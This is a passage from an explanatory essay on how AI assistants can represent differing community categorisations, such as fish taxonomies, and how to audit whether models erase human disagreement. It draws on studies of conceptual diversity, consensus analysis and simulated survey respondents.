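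The assistant also has to know which scheme to use. Guessing from a user's name or location is risky, since even among the Wisconsin experts, a person's community didn't reliably predict how they sorted fish. Kasher and Rubinstein describe a "liberal" rule for group membership, under which people belong exactly when they say they do. That rule seems right here too. The assistant can let Dale pick a set of categories, or show him a few fish that the schemes group differently and ask how he would group them, without asking about his ethnicity.

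### Naming the categories or asking which is meant

When an assistant knows nothing about the user, it can mention the main alternatives, as in Overton pluralism. For example, it might say that many local anglers don't keep white suckers, that other people smoke and eat them, and that the user should check the rules for that stretch of water.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* presents a method for training a single small model to offer several perspectives, without the separate community models and summariser that Modular Pluralism needs. This model takes less compute to run, but its output no longer comes from identifiable communities, so it's harder to check whether anyone holds a given perspective.

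Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They warn that a badly chosen range of answers can create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. "Spirits cause the bleeding" could count as reasonable in Matlab by their test, so medical advice needs a stricter one.

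Alternatively, the assistant can ask which category the user means. Let p be the probability that its default is wrong for this user, C the cost of a wrong answer and Q the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when

pC > Q.

Suppose 30% of users mean something other than the default, a wrong answer wastes ten minutes, and a question takes ten seconds. Asking saves about three minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the user only wants the name of the species, they almost certainly mean the default, and the question is just annoying.

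Asking works only if people can answer, and Dale may not know that "garbage fish" has two meanings until someone points it out. So "Do you want to know whether people here usually keep it, or whether it's good to eat?" is a better question than "What do you mean by 'garbage fish'?"

### The price of keeping schemes apart

*Stereotyping* is the most obvious danger of steering by group. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad descriptions of a group can hide differences among its members' views. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by modelling individuals and showing where each juror falls within the group. An assistant that stores a single scheme for each community lacks this protection, so it should treat the scheme as a starting point that the user can easily change.

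*Privacy* can be a reason for the opposite choice. To seat gay jurors, for example, a developer needs to know which labellers are gay, and Gordon and colleagues worry that attackers could recover such information. A user's answers about food, illness or religion can be just as sensitive. Lowmanstone and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that algorithms did worse on people who had rated fewer texts. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to share less, but it doesn't show that a few answers are always enough.

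Small groups provide little data. If ten people from a community answer a question and half say yes, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred people. Drawing many juries doesn't solve this. Any two juries of 12 from the same 16 experts share at least eight members, so their verdicts will look more stable than the evidence justifies. In the moderators' study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested juror descriptions because the dataset had too few matching people. The designer may have to recruit more people or say that the assistant doesn't know the group's view.

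*Schemes change*, too. A model with an output for each labeller preserves what those people thought when they labelled the data, and some of them may have since changed their minds or left. It therefore helps to date every scheme and store it outside the model, such as in a table the assistant consults. The designer can then correct one community's entry without retraining, which might weaken schemes the model had already learned, as happened with the invented taxonomies.

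Some decisions need one rule for everyone. Suppose a lake has a daily limit on game fish but none on rough fish. If each angler could decide which fish were rough, anglers could avoid the limit by calling their whole catch rough. A platform must likewise either remove a post or leave it up, though it can sometimes set different rules for different forums. Even then, the designer can keep the separate schemes on record and explain the rule in each community's terms. The people who lose the vote can then at least see that the designer counted their answers, and can cite those answers when the rule is reviewed.

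### Matching the design to the situation

Most systems will need more than one of these designs, because they do more than one job. A fishing app could use biologists' species names, one set of legal categories and each user's own groupings for browsing. This table matches the designs to common situations:

| Situation | Design | Kind of pluralism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database has one field, and people mostly agree | Median partition, with the individual sorts kept | None | It can ignore a minority |
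| A catalogue allows several tags per item | Every tag with enough supporters | Closest to Overton | Stray tags, or items with none |
| A researcher wants to predict survey answers | Distribution over labels | Distributional | It hides who disagrees |
| A developer wants to know who disagrees | One output per labeller | None until someone combines the outputs | Worse predictions for dissenters |
| A filter makes one decision about contested posts | Jury learning, with a published jury | Closest to steerable | The developer can choose the outcome |
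| A community or a regular user has a known scheme | Answers conditioned on that scheme | Steerable | Stereotyping, lost privacy and thin data |
| A new user asks for advice on a contested matter | Name the main categories, or ask which is meant | Overton | Long answers and false balance |
| A law or safety threshold applies to everyone | One rule from whoever has authority, explained in local terms | None in the rule itself | People may not accept or understand it |

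## Check whether the system has erased the disagreement

A designer can choose a good way to keep several schemes apart and still end up with an assistant that uses only one. For example, the instructions for a fishing guide might describe both the Menominee and the European-American groupings, but the underlying model may have learned one answer so firmly that it calls the white sucker a garbage fish in nearly every conversation. To check for this, the designer has to compare the finished system's answers with people's.

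### How to run the audit

1. Write down what the system should preserve. A tool for testing surveys should reproduce the full range of people's answers, while a fishing assistant may only need to mention the main views. Advice on bleeding after birth should give the same warning however much local opinion varies.
2. Put the same questions to people from every community the system serves. Include some uncontested items, and ask some of the people again a few weeks later.
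3. Put the questions to the system in several wordings, many times each, with and without a description of the user. Test the version that users will get.
4. Compare the typical answers, separately for each item and community.
5. Compare the spread. Count how often two people differ, how often people differ from their own earlier answers, and how often two of the system's answers differ.
6. Read some of the system's longer answers and record which views each one mentions.

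A system can match people's most common answer and still fail to reproduce how much they disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 anglers call the white sucker a garbage fish, and the assistant does so in 98 of 100 trials. Two random anglers disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, but two of the assistant's answers disagree only about 4% of the time.

Measuring how close the system is to individual people doesn't solve this. If three anglers rate the sucker as food at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, their ratings differ by 4 points on average. An assistant that always answers 5 differs from them by only 2 points on average, so it looks more typical than any of the anglers, even though it never answers 2 or 8.

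Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, found something similar in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was asked 20 times for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 sensitive concepts, such as addiction and gender. For 22 of the concepts, its answers were closer to people's answers than people's answers were to one another. But the distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's answers.

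Matching the spread of people's answers can also mislead. An assistant that labels each fish at random, in the same proportions as the anglers, will match them on every item. But a real angler who refuses to call the sucker garbage will probably also refuse to call its relative, the redhorse, garbage. The designer should check whether the system's answers correlate across items as people's do.

Small changes in method can greatly change the results. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a gemstone, and 30% of the answers were "diamond". When 44 of the models were asked to name "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". Setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero made no noticeable difference for 47 of the 105 models, so a designer should measure the variation rather than assume that the setting controls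 it.

The number of trials also matters. If a view appears in 10% of a system's answers, 20 trials will miss it about 12% of the time, and 50 trials about 0.5% of the time.

### Simulating a population with one model

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether a language model can reproduce *conceptual diversity*, the variation between individuals' concepts. They treated each run of a model as a simulated person and tried two ways of making these people differ, raising the temperature and putting text before the question. The text was usually a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. As controls, they used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the same kind of sentences with the words shuffled, and no added text.

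The study used ten open models in five pairs, all fairly small at 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One model in each pair, which the paper calls "aligned", had been trained on preferences supplied by people or by another AI model. The other had not, though in most cases developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

In the first domain, 150 simulated people chose a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and then chose again. Real people had done the same task earlier. For each person and word, the diversity score is

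|I − P| / √2,

where I is the distance between the person's own two colours and P is the average distance between different people's colours. If someone's two choices are 10 units apart and different people's choices are 32 apart, the score is 22/√2 ≈ 15.6. The average for real people was 15.82, and no model reached it.

The score is meant to separate lasting differences between people from random choices, but it does so imperfectly. Someone who chooses at random might pick colours 12 apart for one word and 52 apart for the next. These distances average 32, the same as between strangers, yet the person scores about 14 on both words. A low score is therefore better evidence of uniformity than a high score is of real diversity.

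For the second domain, Murthy and colleagues used the similarity task that Marti and colleagues had given to people, with the same ten animals and ten politicians. They simulated 1,800 people and used the same kind of clustering to estimate the probability that the group held more than one concept of each word. For real people, the estimate averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and they generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

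The paper's summary states that no model reached human diversity, but in its results for this second domain, a few of the non-aligned models did. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed clusters, so most of the variation seems to have been noise.

Aligned models were generally less diverse than their non-aligned partners in both domains, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models are less diverse than people. Two non-aligned models gave so many invalid colours that their colour data couldn't be used, which left only three complete pairs in that domain. The pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception under some settings. The effect for colours was also small, at about half a point on a scale where people average 15.82.

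Irrelevant and scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did. So telling a model that it is a 60-year-old fishing guide from Wisconsin may vary its answers less than giving it a scrambled sentence about something else, and neither prompt makes it answer like a particular angler.

### Several views in one answer

A model can give everyone the same answer without erasing the disagreement, because the answer may describe it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing bad answers and combining good ones.

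They compared the base version of Llama 2, which had only learned to predict text, with its chat version. Each model answered each of 434 short questions on disputed subjects five times. The chat model's answers were more alike, with an average word overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. They were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37.

Lake and colleagues then used GPT-4 to check what the longer answers had left out. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered it. When the chat answer missed something, the base answer tended to be unhelpful. For example, when asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base model once produced a block of computer data.

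For the disputed questions, GPT-4 also classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model shifted strongly and more consistently towards "both". In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model had become less distributional and more Overton pluralistic.

One of the questions was whether Pluto is a planet, which is a dispute about a category. In an example from Lake and colleagues, the base model answered only that it isn't. The chat model described a long debate and the astronomers' definition, which it said is widely accepted. A reader of the second answer learns that there was a disagreement, but not why anyone would still count Pluto as a planet.

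This is good evidence that less variation between answers doesn't always mean less information. But GPT-4 was itself trained on preferences. If that training taught it to treat an unusual view as unhelpful, the test would count the loss of that view as quality control. The study also covers only small models and English questions, and it doesn't examine views that the base model never learned. That last gap matters especially for a small community whose members have written little online.

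### What each measurement can show

The two studies are compatible because Murthy and colleagues asked for one colour or one animal, which ruled out the answer "both", while Lake and colleagues allowed answers of hundreds of words. Lake and colleagues' findings are therefore reassuring about an assistant that writes paragraphs, but not about a system that puts one tag on each photograph.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can miss |
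|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Whether the system agrees with the majority | Everyone else |
| Spread of repeated answers | Whether different users get different answers | Several views inside one answer |
| Clusters across many items | Whether the variation is organised or random | Whether the clusters match any real community |
| Views mentioned in one answer | Whether a user hears about the alternatives | How fairly the answer treats them |

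*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the last measurement into a score for how much of a set of viewpoints a model's answers cover. A designer can calculate a simple version by hand. If 60% of anglers hold one view of the sucker, 30% a second and 10% a third, an answer that mentions only the two most common views covers two thirds of the views but 90% of the anglers. Reporting both figures makes it harder to overlook a small group.

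The audit should also check what the system does after it describes the views. An assistant might tell Dale that some families smoke suckers, then file his photograph under "garbage fish". The explanation includes both views, but anyone who later searches the photographs will find only one of them.

### Consensus analysis of models' answers

Consensus analysis can compare people and models on both the typical answer and the strength of agreement. Pothugunta and Lalor did this for twelve domains of the World Values Survey. They gave each of their ten models six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 rows of answers for each of the ten countries. They then fitted one answer key to the people's answers and another to the models' 60 rows.

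*Consensus consistency* is the proportion of questions on which the two keys give the same answer after rounding. *Difference in variance* compares how much of the variation the first factor explains in each group:

(first eigenvalue / sum of all eigenvalues, for models) − (the same ratio, for people).

A positive difference means that the models agree with one another more strongly than the people do. Three domains show how the two measures can come apart. "Less diverse" and "more diverse" here refer to the ethnic diversity of five countries each, such as Japan and Greece in the first group and Peru and the United States in the second:

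| Domain | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Less diverse | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| | More diverse | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | Less diverse | 0.48 | +0.15 |
| | More diverse | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| Well-being | Less diverse | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| | More diverse | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The models usually gave the same answers as people on corruption but exaggerated how much people agree, so an audit that checked only typical answers would have passed them. The models agreed with one another on science and technology, but their answers often differed from people's. On well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with one another far less than people did.

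Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a community. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found the same problem when it compared models with people from several cultures. The models' ratings of emotions correlated at 0.72 on average with one another, but at only 0.47 with people's ratings.

Some of the differences between domains may come from the number of possible answers, which is four for the corruption questions and ten for the science questions. If the human key for a science question is 7.4 and the models' key is 7.6, they round to 7 and 8 and count as a mismatch, so some of the poor results on science could be near misses.

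The well-being questions ask how often a person's family has gone without things such as food, medicine or shelter. They have no shared answer key in the usual sense, because each person is reporting on a different family. In a rich country, most people can truthfully answer "never", so their answers agree strongly without any shared belief. The models' weak agreement shows that they failed to reproduce this pattern, but it reveals little about concepts.

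Treating the 60 rows as respondents is also a problem. Six prompts to the same model aren't six independent people, and five of the ten models belong to one family, Qwen. Suppose every pair of different models correlates at 0.3, and a model's answers don't depend on the prompt. The 60 rows then behave like ten respondents. With N respondents who all correlate at r, the first factor explains

r + (1 − r)/N

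of the variance. That is 0.37 for ten respondents but about 0.30 for a thousand, so the models would seem to agree more than equally varied people. This could explain part of the positive differences. To check, a designer could repeatedly draw human samples with as many people as there are models, and use one row from each model.

The models are old by now, and most of the survey concerns values and experiences, such as whether Peruvians consider journalists corrupt, rather than how they classify things like fish. But the method would work just as well on a table of pile sorts.

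### Tests of newer models

Parikh included much newer models, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and did ask about categories. Parikh asked each model to name one member of a category, usually eight times per category, for up to 96 categories. This is close to asking people for the first item on a free list, so Parikh compared the results with lists that American students made around 2004.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of the students named it first. Pooling many answers from each model could distort this comparison, so Parikh also gave each model one vote. In the 14 categories with enough human data, the top answer received an average of 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'.

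Asking for variety may not help much. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. An assistant told to "include a minority view" could similarly give every user the same minority view.

The study can't show that these models have narrow concepts, because a model that always names oak may still classify a willow as a tree. The study also doesn't test whether a model would describe several views if given enough room.

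Parikh's results suggest that preference training isn't the main cause of the uniformity. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B gave the panel's favourite answer 23% of the time as a base model. This rose to 54% after the developers trained it on example answers, and then only to 58% after preference training. Part of the first rise may come from the model learning to answer questions at all. Still, Murthy and colleagues mostly compared models that had already been trained on example answers, so their comparison could miss much of the change.

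Some uniformity arises before preference training. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models had already lost the variation within each emotion concept after their initial training on text. If a view is missing at that stage, the designer can't restore it by using less preference training and must instead collect it from people.

### The missing test on folk taxonomies

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares a language model with data on folk taxonomies, such as the Itza' or Menominee sorts. Recent biology tests measure something else. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) scores 20 models on how well they identify organisms in the scientific taxonomy. A model could do well on that benchmark without being able to report that the Itza' group bats with birds.

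Data on common names would help only a little. *CrypticBio* (2025), a dataset of species that are easy to confuse, draws on a catalogue with common names in 1,091 language files. These names could be used to test whether a model knows what people call a fish, but not whether it knows which fish they group together.

The closest cross-cultural evidence comes from Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They gave models three items, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, and asked which two go together. In earlier research, East Asians were more likely than Americans to pair items by their relationship, as with the seagull and the sky. The models showed the opposite pattern. The American model GPT-4o averaged 8.1 on a scale of preference for such pairings, and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 averaged 6.0.

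The language of the prompt affected the two models in opposite ways. ERNIE scored 5.3 in Chinese and 6.8 in English. The averages for the two models were 7.1 in Chinese and 7.0 in English, so GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English. Averaging hid this difference and made the prompt language seem not to matter. Auditors can therefore erase a disagreement themselves if they combine models' scores too early.

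The nearest test of pile sorts comes from website and software design, where researchers call the method card sorting. In *Card Sorting Simulator*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025) had GPT-4o sort the cards from 28 existing studies with 1,399 participants. A single grouping by the model scored 0.68 on average against the participants' combined grouping, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical groups. Matching the combined grouping exactly would have required moving about 11 cards. Agreement was lower in studies with more cards or more complicated labels.

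A designer could test this with the Wisconsin fish. The model would sort the 44 kinds several times, with and without a request to sort as a Menominee expert would. The designer would correlate each result with the 32 experts' distance matrices and check whether the Menominee version matches the Menominee experts' sorts more closely than the shared key predicts. The published findings may be in the model's training text, so it would be safer to add some new sorts from people who weren't in the study.

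### Why simulated respondents can't replace people

Having a model play the people in step 2 would save money but defeat the purpose of the audit. If the system has lost the Menominee way of grouping fish, its imitation of a Menominee expert will lack it too, and the comparison won't reveal the loss. Using a second model only partly solves this, since models often resemble one another more than they resemble people.

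Running one model many times is not a substitute for asking many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret sentences with "only" and "even". For "only", the model gave the highest possible rating on every trial, while people's ratings varied. The paper concludes that variation between one model's runs is noise around a single judgement.

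Personas can produce too little variety or too much noise. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the associations that real and simulated groups made with ambiguous pictures, and found less variety within the simulated groups. When Kuric and colleagues asked for simulated individual participants instead of one overall grouping of the cards, the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. In 5 of the 28 studies, all the simulated participants sorted the cards identically, and in the other 23, the sorts were too noisy.

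A consensus test won't reliably detect such a panel, because panels pass it by agreeing. The four-persona panels in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* passed easily, and with one of the models they were unanimous on about 91% of the moral dilemmas.

Small communities are most at risk, because simulated Menominee experts may repeat the kind of mistakes the European-American anglers made about their Menominee neighbours.

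Simulated respondents can still help a designer prepare a study. Kuric and colleagues suggest using them for quick feedback on the cards before recruiting participants, when a confusing label is easier to fix. Pothugunta and Lalor say their results aren't meant to replace asking people what they believe.

Real people can also reject the questions, as four of the Menominee experts did when they declined to lump or split their piles. A model told to return a complete sort would probably have filled in the missing levels.
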